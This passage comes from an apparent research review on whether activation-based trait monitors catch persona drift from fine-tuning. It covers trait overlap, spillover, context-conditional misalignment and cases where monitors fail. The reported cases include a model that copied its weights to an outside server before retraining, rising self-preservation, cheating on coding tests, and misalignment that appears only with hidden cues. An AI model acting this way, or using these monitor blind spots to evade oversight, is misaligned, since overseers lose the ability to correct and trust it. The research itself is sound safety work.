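|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These numbers are small, since 70 percent of the variance would have taken more than a hundred components if the roles had pointed in unrelated directions. The first role component is also very similar across the three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie at one end of it. Reviewers and consultants lie at the other end, and the default assistant is almost at the edge of that end. Lu and colleagues call a closely related direction the Assistant Axis, which they calculate by subtracting the average role vector from the average activation of the default assistant.

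Steering the models away from the assistant end of this axis made them more likely to take on other identities, and steering them towards it reduced harmful answers when they were prompted to play a harmful character.

A short trait list can cover more when the space of characters is low-dimensional. But the seven directions that cover 70 percent of the trait variance in Llama are the principal components, and seven traits picked from the list will normally cover less. A long list also adds less than its length suggests, because directions that nearly coincide register some changes very weakly. If two directions have a cosine of 0.95, a change of length 1 along their sum moves both readings by 0.99, but an equally long change along their difference moves each by only 0.16. Although both changes lie in the span of the two directions, a monitor could easily miss the second among differences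 between seeds.

### The variance that persona components leave out

Another result in the study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Lu and colleagues analyzed 18,777 assistant answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They found that the persona components accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the answers.

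That is plausible because the figure describes how answers to thousands of different requests vary, and an answer about a soup recipe differs from one about a database error mainly in its subject. A model with a constant character would still show a great deal of such variance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to expect subject matter in the effects of training too. An automated agent could identify what a model had been fine-tuned for from the difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning. This worked even when the earlier model was the raw pre-trained one, so that the difference also included all the training that had turned it into a chat model. A large residual change after training on medical texts may therefore mostly reflect a stronger tendency to represent medical topics.

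But the attribution to content and syntax is an interpretation that the variance figure does not test. Character and style overlap. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applies PCA to a different list of personas, and the third component runs from a persona that uses emoji to one that writes in capitals. Such a difference counts as persona or as syntax depending on what the researchers put on their list.

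The same paper describes a more direct test, which separates activations into a persona part and a content part, then trains linear and nonlinear classifiers to recover the persona from the content part alone. If they succeed on new examples, the content part contains information about character. A similar test on the variance that Lu and colleagues left unexplained would be more informative than the size of that variance.

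The share of variance a direction explains is a poor guide to its importance. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single direction from the activations influenced whether a model refused requests. A direction may explain very little of the variance across ordinary chats and still matter greatly for safety, while a component that explains much of it may only reflect whether an answer contains computer code.

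The 19.4 to 33.6 percent is also hard to compare with chance, because Lu and colleagues do not say alongside it how many persona components they counted. If they counted all of them, the same number of random directions would be expected to explain roughly 5 to 10 percent, given the number of dimensions in these models' activations. If they counted only the 4 to 19 components in the table, random directions would explain well under 1 percent, and the persona components would explain far more than chance.

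This figure also does not measure the share of fine-tuning drift that a trait monitor detects. The monitor runs the same prompts before and after training, so differences in subject between prompts cancel out. The share of drift inside the span could be much higher or lower than a third. The unexplained variance therefore does not establish whether models have hidden character traits, even if it is attributed to content.

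Lu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They think their list of characters is probably incomplete and suspect that their data is missing some dimensions of persona. They also think that the model's weights likely encode some aspects of the assistant that don't appear explicitly in its activations, and that the assumption of a straight direction for the assistant is probably flawed. The low dimensionality somewhat reassures them that they have found at least the important components.

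That reassurance is fairly weak, because if a whole kind of character were missing from the list, the remaining ones would look just as low-dimensional. The selection also favours characters that Claude could think of and that the models could perform on request, but fine-tuning could produce a disposition that fails one or both of these conditions. None of the three models was a frontier model or had reasoning training switched on, so the counts in the table may not apply to the systems that developers now train.

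### Why one change moves several readings

Real trait directions are not perpendicular. The matrix DᵀD, called the Gram matrix and written G, records how much they overlap. For directions of length one, its entries are the cosines between them. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses it to calculate what happens when researchers steer several traits at once, and the same algebra applies to a change made by training. Suppose training moves the activation by amounts c₁, c₂ and so on along the trait directions. The reading for trait j then changes by

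Δsⱼ = Gⱼ₁c₁ + Gⱼ₂c₂ + …

Movement along one direction also changes the projection onto every direction that overlaps with it, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. The paper calls this geometric leakage.

In the invented model, the harmlessness and sycophancy directions have a cosine of −0.48. At the late checkpoint, the harmlessness reading had changed by −2.4 and the sycophancy reading by +1.8, before scaling. Solving the equations gives a movement of −2.0 along harmlessness and +0.84 along sycophancy. The fall in harmlessness therefore accounts for 0.96 (2.0 × 0.48) of the 1.8 rise in the sycophancy reading, or more than half.

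Overlap of this size is common. Among the seven directions that Nghiem and colleagues used, the average absolute cosine ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma, and the largest was 0.66. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In four models, three components explained 93 to 96 percent of the variance among the directions. That share is high partly because there were only five directions. Three components would explain 75 percent even if all five were perpendicular and PCA subtracted their mean first.

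*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) provides stronger evidence, with 385 trait directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Two components, one for intellect and competence and the other for warmth, explained 59 percent of the variance. They closely match the two axes that a 1968 study by Rosenberg and colleagues found in people's judgements of which trait words are similar. Some of the overlap between the directions may therefore come from the way people associate traits.

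Some of the overlap between trait directions comes from the examples used to extract them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy and found hardly any training examples that were warm without being sycophantic. The paper attributes the overlap to examples that were meant to display one trait but displayed both. Making the two directions perpendicular by calculation made the results clearer but could not supply the missing examples.

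The directions in some trait lists overlap less. *PERSONA* (2026) reports approximately perpendicular directions, but steering a model to be more nervous still increased its carelessness by 18 percent as much as its nervousness. Overlap also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the directions for the same pair of attributes could be almost perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so cosines from one layer cannot be used to predict how readings at another will interact.

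Solving for the movements with the Gram matrix removes the double counting only among the listed traits. Suppose the invented model also has an unlisted trait, permissiveness, with the direction (0, 1, 0). The late checkpoint's change of (0, 3, 0) is then an increase in permissiveness alone. The two readings are the same as before, and the equations still return a fall in harmlessness and a rise in sycophancy, plus a residual change. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so choosing between them requires testing how the model behaves.

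An alarm can work without identifying which trait changed, because calibration links the whole pattern of readings to measured misalignment. Overlap helps in this example, since 70 percent of the squared length of the permissiveness direction lies in the span of the two listed trait directions. A change in an unlisted trait can therefore still set off the alarm, although it appears as a change in the listed traits.

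Two characters can also have the same projection and behave differently. Lu and colleagues asked models to play one of the 275 roles, then made a harmful request in the next turn. The second answer was harmful more often when the first lay further from the assistant end of the axis, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

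## Does fine-tuning change traits that nobody chose to measure?

Training a model to show one trait regularly changes others, including some that seem unrelated, and researchers can predict these side effects only roughly. Most earlier work described them one case at a time, but Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured them across a set of traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They use "spillover" to mean a change in a trait that the training did not target.

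### The spillover study

Hunter and colleagues chose 24 traits from personality psychology and AI safety, including cooperation, caring about the user, narcissism, spitefulness and claiming to be sentient. For each trait, they prepared 50 training questions, at least 100 test questions and a scoring rubric from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest.

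A question that measures two traits at once would make one trait falsely appear to spill over into the other. The researchers scored every example answer on every other trait's scale and removed or rewrote questions that affected several scores. They concede that this cannot separate traits completely, since almost any natural text contains hints about many behaviours.

They then tried to raise each trait in four ways:

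- a system prompt that told the model to show the trait
- in-context learning, which puts eight example answers into the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely

The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, its base version (the model before chat training) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They didn't try every method on every model, which left 240 combinations, and they ran each one once. They dropped 24 runs that had little effect on their own target and tested the remaining versions on all 24 traits.

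They report changes in a unit called logit-z. Each score s becomes a fraction between 0 and 1, and then a logit:

q = (s + 0.5) / 101, logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 59 adds 0.36, while a rise from 90 to 99 adds 2.04. The researchers average the logits over a trait's test questions and divide by the standard deviation of the logits for single questions. They calculate that standard deviation over the original model and all the versions produced by the same method. Spillover is the resulting number after the intervention minus the number before it. A spillover of 1.10 means that the average answer moved up by 1.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 2, an answer that scored 10 before would score about 51 afterwards.

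In a typical run, the average change in the other traits was about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait. Runs that changed the target trait more also tended to change the other traits more.

### Harmless targets and concerning side effects

Training some harmless traits also changed dangerous ones. These are the largest such effects of supervised fine-tuning that appeared in all three models, with sizes averaged across the models.

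| Trait targeted by training | Trait that also rose | Change in logit-z |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

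Some of these changes are easy to explain afterwards. A character that claims to have experiences has a reason to want to go on existing, and a cooperative one might go along with a bad request. But cooperation training also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user, by 0.52 in each case, which is the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Training for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2, while a forecast based on human personality showed almost no change.

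Harmless training raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait. Self-preservation is not one of the seven traits in Nghiem and colleagues' monitor. The monitor might still react to it, because a self-preservation direction could overlap with the ones for power-seeking or corrigibility, but Hunter and colleagues did not test any trait monitor on these models.

Overlap between trait directions is unlikely to explain all of this spillover. Geometric leakage is symmetric, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. If leakage were the main cause, training for trait A should change trait B about as much as equally strong training for B changes A. Hunter and colleagues checked this with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between the A-to-B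 and B-to-A effects was only 0.18. Training for spitefulness, for example, changed the models' style of reasoning far more than training for a style of reasoning changed spitefulness. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56. Some asymmetry would appear anyway because the runs differed in how strongly they moved their target traits, and behaviour need not change in proportion to a projection.

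Because of this asymmetry, a developer who uses supervised fine-tuning would get a poor list of traits to watch by training a model to be spiteful and noting which harmless traits change with it. Training on those traits would not necessarily make a model spiteful.

### Drift that occurs whatever the target

Some of the spillover has little to do with the target trait. As a control, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on data built the same way but without a target trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did.

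They also averaged each trait's spillover across all the runs that targeted something else. In Qwen3.5-9B this average was +0.72 for claiming sentience, +0.56 for compliance with harmful requests and −0.99 for caring about the user. Neutral training moved the same three traits in the same directions, but only by 0.15, 0.15 and 0.34. Across all traits and models, the average spillover and the shift from neutral training had a correlation of 0.46.

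On average, fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B's traits towards those of its base model. Traits on which the base model scored higher than the chat model tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. A general pull towards the middle of the scale could produce part of this, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for that. They interpret this to mean that Qwen's developers gave the chat model some of its character late in training, and that almost any further fine-tuning partly undoes it.

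Comparing each fine-tuned model with one trained on matched harmless data, as Kaplan advises, hides any drift the two models share. That drift can include a real loss of caution, as it did in his own experiment. A developer should therefore also test the comparison model's behaviour rather than assume its character is unchanged.

The source of the training answers also affects how traits change. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers written by three other models, with no instruction to show any trait. When Qwen3-8B had written the answers, Llama's traits moved towards Qwen's, and the changes had a correlation of 0.90 with the original differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 for answers by GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38, no better than chance, for answers by Nemotron. A developer who inspects such data for harmful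 content might find nothing wrong and still not know how the data will change the model.

### How well can anyone predict the spillover?

The table gives the correlation between the spillover from supervised fine-tuning and several attempts to predict it.

| Basis of the prediction | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 |
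| Average spillover from training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Neutral training | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in human personality | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

Claude could read the definitions, questions and scoring rubrics for all 24 traits, but not the results. The researchers gave it various theories to work from. One told it to assume that traits are directions in activation space and that spillover depends on how closely they align. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than letting Claude use its own judgement. (Claude had to guess how the directions align, so this does not test predictions made from measured cosines.)

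The figure of 0.71 is the most encouraging, but it comes from models that were trained on the same examples, and two of the three are versions of the same model. Some of the agreement may come from incidental cues in those examples that affect any model similarly. In-context learning predicted the spillover much less consistently, doing well in the Qwen base model (0.67) but hardly at all in the chat version (0.16).

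The side effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were only weakly correlated, even though both methods targeted the same traits in the same models. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate everything about another writer's answers, while reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score in the model's own answers. Developers commonly use both methods, but Nghiem and colleagues calibrated and tested their monitor on supervised fine-tuning, so there is little reason to assume that the same traits would be the right ones to watch during reinforcement learning.

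A developer who draws up a trait list by thinking about what the training data might affect is doing much what Claude did, and may do no better. It would be safer to run the planned training on another model first, score its behaviour on a broad set of traits, and add any that changed to the list. A system prompt can replace the trial run and takes less compute. Neither method can detect a change in a trait that is missing from the broad set. Hunter and colleagues chose all 24 of their traits in advance, so even their study does not measure how much changed outside them. They recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmless data.

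### Do the changes appear in activations?

Hunter and colleagues report one experiment on activations, in an appendix. It used an earlier version of their dataset and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so its results cannot be compared trait by trait with those above. They fine-tuned 24 copies of the model, each for one trait, and measured how the average activation at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts changed. This gave one direction of change per copy.

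All 24 changes pointed partly the same way, with positive cosines between all 276 pairs, from 0.09 to 0.84. A single shared axis accounted for about half of each change's length, and so about a quarter of its squared length. Most of each change therefore lay in other directions. Still, if the shared axis overlaps with a trait direction, that trait's reading will move in every run, whatever the training was meant to do. Because training started from a base model, the axis may largely reflect learning to answer questions like an assistant.

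The researchers then removed the shared axis to see whether the rest of the activation changes matched the models' behaviour. Training for traits that behave as opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, produced changes no more opposed than those of randomly chosen pairs. Behavioural tests on the earlier dataset had also yielded six factors, or groups of traits that tend to rise and fall together. Only one, empathy, appeared in the activation changes above chance. The results were similar at layers 18 and 27.

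This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's new character from how its activations changed. It is weaker evidence against trait monitors, because the researchers did not project the changes onto trait directions, and a calibrated rule can use even small projections.

### New characters that were hard to foresee

The spillover study measured only traits that someone had thought to include, but some training produces changes that no ordinary list would cover. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the model then said the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The model had apparently taken on a nineteenth-century character. Such a character need not be any less honest, helpful or willing to accept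 correction, so it is not obvious which of the seven trait readings would change.

In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim that they were conscious. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026), in *What happens when a model thinks it is AGI*, the models' stated preferences then changed on several other matters, including sadness about being shut down, a wish for memory and opposition to monitoring. Hunter and colleagues similarly found that self-preservation rose after training on claims of sentience. These accounts of the two experiments report changes in what the models said but no activation readings, so they don't show whether a trait monitor would have raised an alarm.

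In a similar experiment, Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained three models to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. The training data mixed 600 questions and answers about identity with 600 ordinary instructions, and left out any mention of escaping, resisting shutdown or evading oversight. They then tested the models in simulated situations with working tools. On a combined score for concerning behaviour, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.35 after this training, against 3.90 for a control model trained to say that it was not AGI. In a scenario that revealed the model was about to be retrained, it sent a copy of its own weights to an outside server in both attempts, while the original model and the control never did.

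The evidence is thin, with 20 transcripts per model and one training run per condition. In the two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference from the control was within the margin of error. A commenter on the post suggested that the training had really taught arrogance and lying, and the discussion did not settle the point. If so, monitoring a list of traits that included narcissism or dishonesty might have detected the change. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested only behaviour, and outside researchers cannot read GPT-4.1's activations because OpenAI has not released its weights.

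A less serious case shows that unlisted changes also reach widely used products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. The company later traced the habit to reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward tended to score answers with creature words higher. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as in all other responses.

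During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks that later supervised fine-tuning on the models' own answers helped spread the habit. It found the problem through users' complaints about an overfamiliar tone, a safety researcher who had noticed the mentions of creatures, and word counts. It reports no activation readings. A direction for playfulness or humour might have picked up some of the change, but a rise in that reading would probably not have led a developer to look for goblin mentions.

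In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how far a learned habit spreads beyond the system prompt used in training. Mentioning goblins was one of the four habits they tested. They trained 120 models. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how much activations under each training prompt differed from those under the default prompt. The larger the difference, the more the habit stayed confined to its training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations can therefore help predict how widely a behaviour outside the monitored set will spread, but not what the behaviour is.

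A developer can also look for the causes in the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) attributes many surprising behaviours to accidental patterns in that data, such as a phrasing style that often occurs with refusals. In one case, models learned to reject true statements because the data contained many examples of rejecting false ones. Removing those examples, or adding others that accept true statements, reduced the problem. A habit with an identifiable cause can in principle be fixed, but someone usually has to notice the habit before looking for its cause.

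### The training objective and the layers trained

Even with the same subject matter, how much training changes a model's character can depend on the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on harmless tasks and measured how often the models gave answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the Dark Triad.

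Nghiem and colleagues used GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, as a harmless control. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on it, most changes were within the margin of error at small and medium amounts of training. With 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the Dark Triad scores clearly rose under both ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, which is meant to keep the model from learning to behave badly unasked. It did little to prevent the increase.

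Two objectives produced no measurable drift at any scale. One, called ORPO, combines supervised learning with a comparison between better and worse answers. The other adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. But after 800,000 tokens, ORPO reached only 60.0 percent accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5 percent for inoculation prompting.

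Standard tests of truthfulness, toxic language and gender bias stayed mostly stable throughout, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the change in Dark Triad answers. The Dark Triad questions could also miss changes in other traits, and Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that st )able answers to them do not show that a model's alignment as a whole is intact. They did not measure activations, so their results do not show whether ORPO and the KL penalty also keep trait projections stable.

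A KL penalty doesn't require a list of traits. Zhao and colleagues used one to preserve a model's default character during reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the model learned to cheat on coding tasks in 42 to 55 percent of cases, passing the visible tests without solving the problem. The penalty reduced that rate to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. However, the penalty limits change only to the extent that the change affects the answers it compares, so changes that appear only in other answers can go unpenalized.

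How far a behaviour spreads also depends on which layers are trained. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. Training only the last three layers generally spread unsafe behaviour less than training only the first three, even when the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject was the same. A developer might therefore train only late layers to limit the spread. The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built would then register no drift, because it reads a layer before the trained ones.

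### The case for a short list

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, also gives reason to think that a modest list of traits could capture much of what matters. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then works as evidence about the Assistant. If an example shows the Assistant inserting security holes into code without being asked, training makes the model more likely to portray a character who would do that, such as a malicious one. On this view, emergent misalignment is a switch to a character that the model had already learned to simulate.

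Marks and colleagues cite researchers who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Steering with it strengthened or suppressed the misaligned behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Marks and colleagues argue from such evidence that dangerous behaviour will tend to come from familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and that models will represent these traits much as they did before. They conclude that monitoring a list of traits chosen by researchers may be productive.

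They caution that the representations models reuse from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those they learn later, in which case researchers would mostly find the reused ones and overestimate how common they are. The bird experiment also shows that a fixed list could be insufficient even if the theory is right, because a person from the nineteenth century is a familiar character that few developers would think to check for.

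The spillover study supports a short list in another way. Hunter and colleagues applied factor analysis to 19 of their traits and found three factors, which together account for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness and spitefulness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

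All three factors appeared in each of the models. Their similarity between models was at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, while the similarity in shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that the characters a model can play vary along a small number of dimensions.

However, some of the most worrying side effects fall outside the three factors. Self-preservation is almost unrelated to any of them, with no absolute loading above 0.07. Compliance with harmful requests was one of five traits left out of the factor analysis because they are not personality traits. The researchers also removed the drift that occurs regardless of the target by subtracting each method's average spillover before looking for factors. A monitor built on the three factors could describe many differences between fine-tuned models and still miss the effects of training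 on claims of sentience.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that, after they rescaled the rates to stretch both ends of the scale, the rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject predicted the rate in another along roughly the same line for all five models. When they predicted the results of a model left out of the fit, the line typically explained 67 percent of the variance for unsafe answers and 94 percent for sycophantic ones. A developer who has listed the right trait may therefore not need to test it in every subject. However, the result covers only how far these two traits spread across subjects, so it does not help developers find other traits that may have changed.

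Hunter and colleagues judge the persona selection model to be "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". Training moves models along axes that partly resemble human personality. But the theory does not explain why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait have such different side effects, and telling Claude to reason from the theory did not clearly improve its forecasts. Marks and colleagues also leave open how complete their account is. They describe how a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention. None of those characters would need to have engagement as a goal, so a monitor could find nothing unusual in any of their traits. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to learn such behaviour.

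## Can a model's character change only in certain contexts?

A fine-tuned model can answer ordinary questions as the original did but give harmful answers when a prompt contains a cue from the training data, such as a mention of fish or a request for Python code. If none of a trait monitor's prompts contains the cue, the monitor may not detect the change, even when it uses the right trait directions.

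### Constant and conditional changes

In the simplest picture of fine-tuning, training adds the same vector b to every activation at some layer, whatever the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin had this picture in mind when they compared fine-tuning to steering. If this picture is right, the average activation also moves by b and the reading for a trait direction d changes by b · d, so it hardly matters which prompts the developer uses to take the reading. Alternatively, the change may depend on the input, and could be large for prompts about fishing and zero for everything else.

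Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for something close to the first picture. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several narrow tasks, such as always choosing the riskier of two options, with a LoRA adapter on a single layer. They then recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Among the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity nearly always had an absolute value close to 1, which means the adapter pushed activations along almost the same line in both texts.

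This doesn't quite establish a constant vector. The absolute value of a cosine ignores both length and sign, so an adapter could have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another and still score 1. The comparison also excluded the only task in which a model was trained to behave differently when a trigger was present.

Other work suggests that adding a constant vector can reproduce much, but not all, of the effect of fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning in nearly every case. Where the vectors did worse, LoRA usually matched full fine-tuning.

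Finetuning on uniform data may change a model in all contexts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* proposes that when every training example shares a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. The researchers tested this on three models trained to believe false facts. When they undid the change along the average difference in activations between the original and finetuned models, all three finetuned models became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

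When the researchers mixed web text into the training data, the constant trace faded. One part web text to ten parts training data was enough to shrink it substantially. With equal parts, an automated agent that examined the activations could on average identify at most the broad topic. This was partly because the models also learned the false facts less well, but the result suggests that averaging activations detects less when the training data is varied.

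Suppose a fifth of the recipes in a dataset are poisonous, and these are exactly the ones with fish. A constant push towards poisoning improves the model's predictions on those recipes but worsens them on the rest. A push that occurs only when fish is mentioned brings the same improvement without worsening the other predictions, so training tends to favor the conditional change.

Mixing has no such effect if nothing in the prompt marks the harmful examples. In Kaplan's experiment, correct and harmful answers followed the same kind of medical question. The model had no obvious cue to learn, which may be why its readings on power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful answers.

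### How averaging dilutes a conditional change

Suppose that a share p of the test prompts activates a shift δ in a trait reading, and that the other prompts activate none. The average reading then moves by

p × δ + (1 − p) × 0 = pδ

With one such prompt among the 115 in the seven-trait monitor, pδ is δ/115, and with none it is zero.

In the invented example from the first section, the late checkpoint had a predicted misalignment rate of 12 percent, against 1 percent for the original model, and the alarm was set at 6 percent. If the same shift occurred on only a share p of the prompts, the linear rule would predict 1 + 11p percent. The alarm would go off only if p were above 5/11, which means at least 53 of the 115 prompts. If the shift occurred on only 12 prompts, the prediction would be about 2.1 percent, well below the alarm threshold.

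A random sample of 115 prompts from real conversations would not reliably include the cue that triggers the change. If 1 percent of conversations contain the cue, the chance that none of the prompts does is 0.99¹¹⁵, or about 31 percent. If 0.1 percent of conversations contain it, the chance is about 89 percent.

A developer could avoid the dilution by looking at the change on each prompt separately, since a large shift on one of them might stand out. But this works only if at least one prompt contains the cue. If the activations on all the test prompts are unchanged, total drift and the residual change are zero and any sparse autoencoder readings stay the same, so adding more directions cannot reveal the change in character.

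### Conditional misalignment

Conditional misalignment is misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues related to the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied it by testing three common ways of preventing emergent misalignment: diluting the harmful data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

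In one experiment, researchers wrote recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish or seafood. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10, 20 or 30 percent poisonous recipes. Then they asked the models eight standard questions on unrelated topics, and a version of each that mentioned the sea or fish.

None of the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. But a GPT-4o model whose training data was 20 percent poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. This model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the misalignment.

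The effect was much larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed programming answers containing security holes with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked each model questions unrelated to programming, with and without a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the coding prompt, at any mix up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
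|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even a model trained on a mixture that was 90 percent insecure code looked almost safe on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o's overall rate of misaligned answers hardly changed as the share of insecure code rose from 20 to 90 percent, and on some questions it fell.

Further training on harmless data worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its misalignment rate fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41 percent with the coding prompt, or about ten of the 2,400 answers sampled. All the misalignment they describe came from two of the eight questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so some effect remained, but this is the weakest of their results.

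Inoculation prompting had more complicated effects. One set of training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked its name in that format. The researchers also trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time when the instruction was absent. With the instruction, these models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which a developer would be unlikely to think of as a trigger.

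Inoculation still cut misaligned answers to the standard questions in this experiment from 11 to 6 percent, although the rate rose to 13 percent when the instruction was present. In other experiments, two changes to the training data reduced this conditional effect. When the researchers taught GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, it later gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time under the inoculation prompt if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 percent if another model had. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding step-by-step reasoning to the training data helped more. The rate was 3.1 percent with the reasoning, 6.3 percent with the same answers after the reasoning was removed, and 18.4 percent in an earlier run on data generated without any reasoning.

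Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on harmful data causes some misalignment that appears in any context and some that appears only in certain contexts. GPT-4o shows both when trained on insecure code alone: about 20 percent of its answers are misaligned on ordinary prompts and 65 percent on prompts that resemble programming tasks. The three preventive methods mostly remove the misalignment that appears in any context.

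All these experiments were small, but there is evidence of a similar pattern in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues recount a study in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts then removed the misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The cue in this case is the model's use as an agent, which a monitor that reads only chat prompts would not cover.

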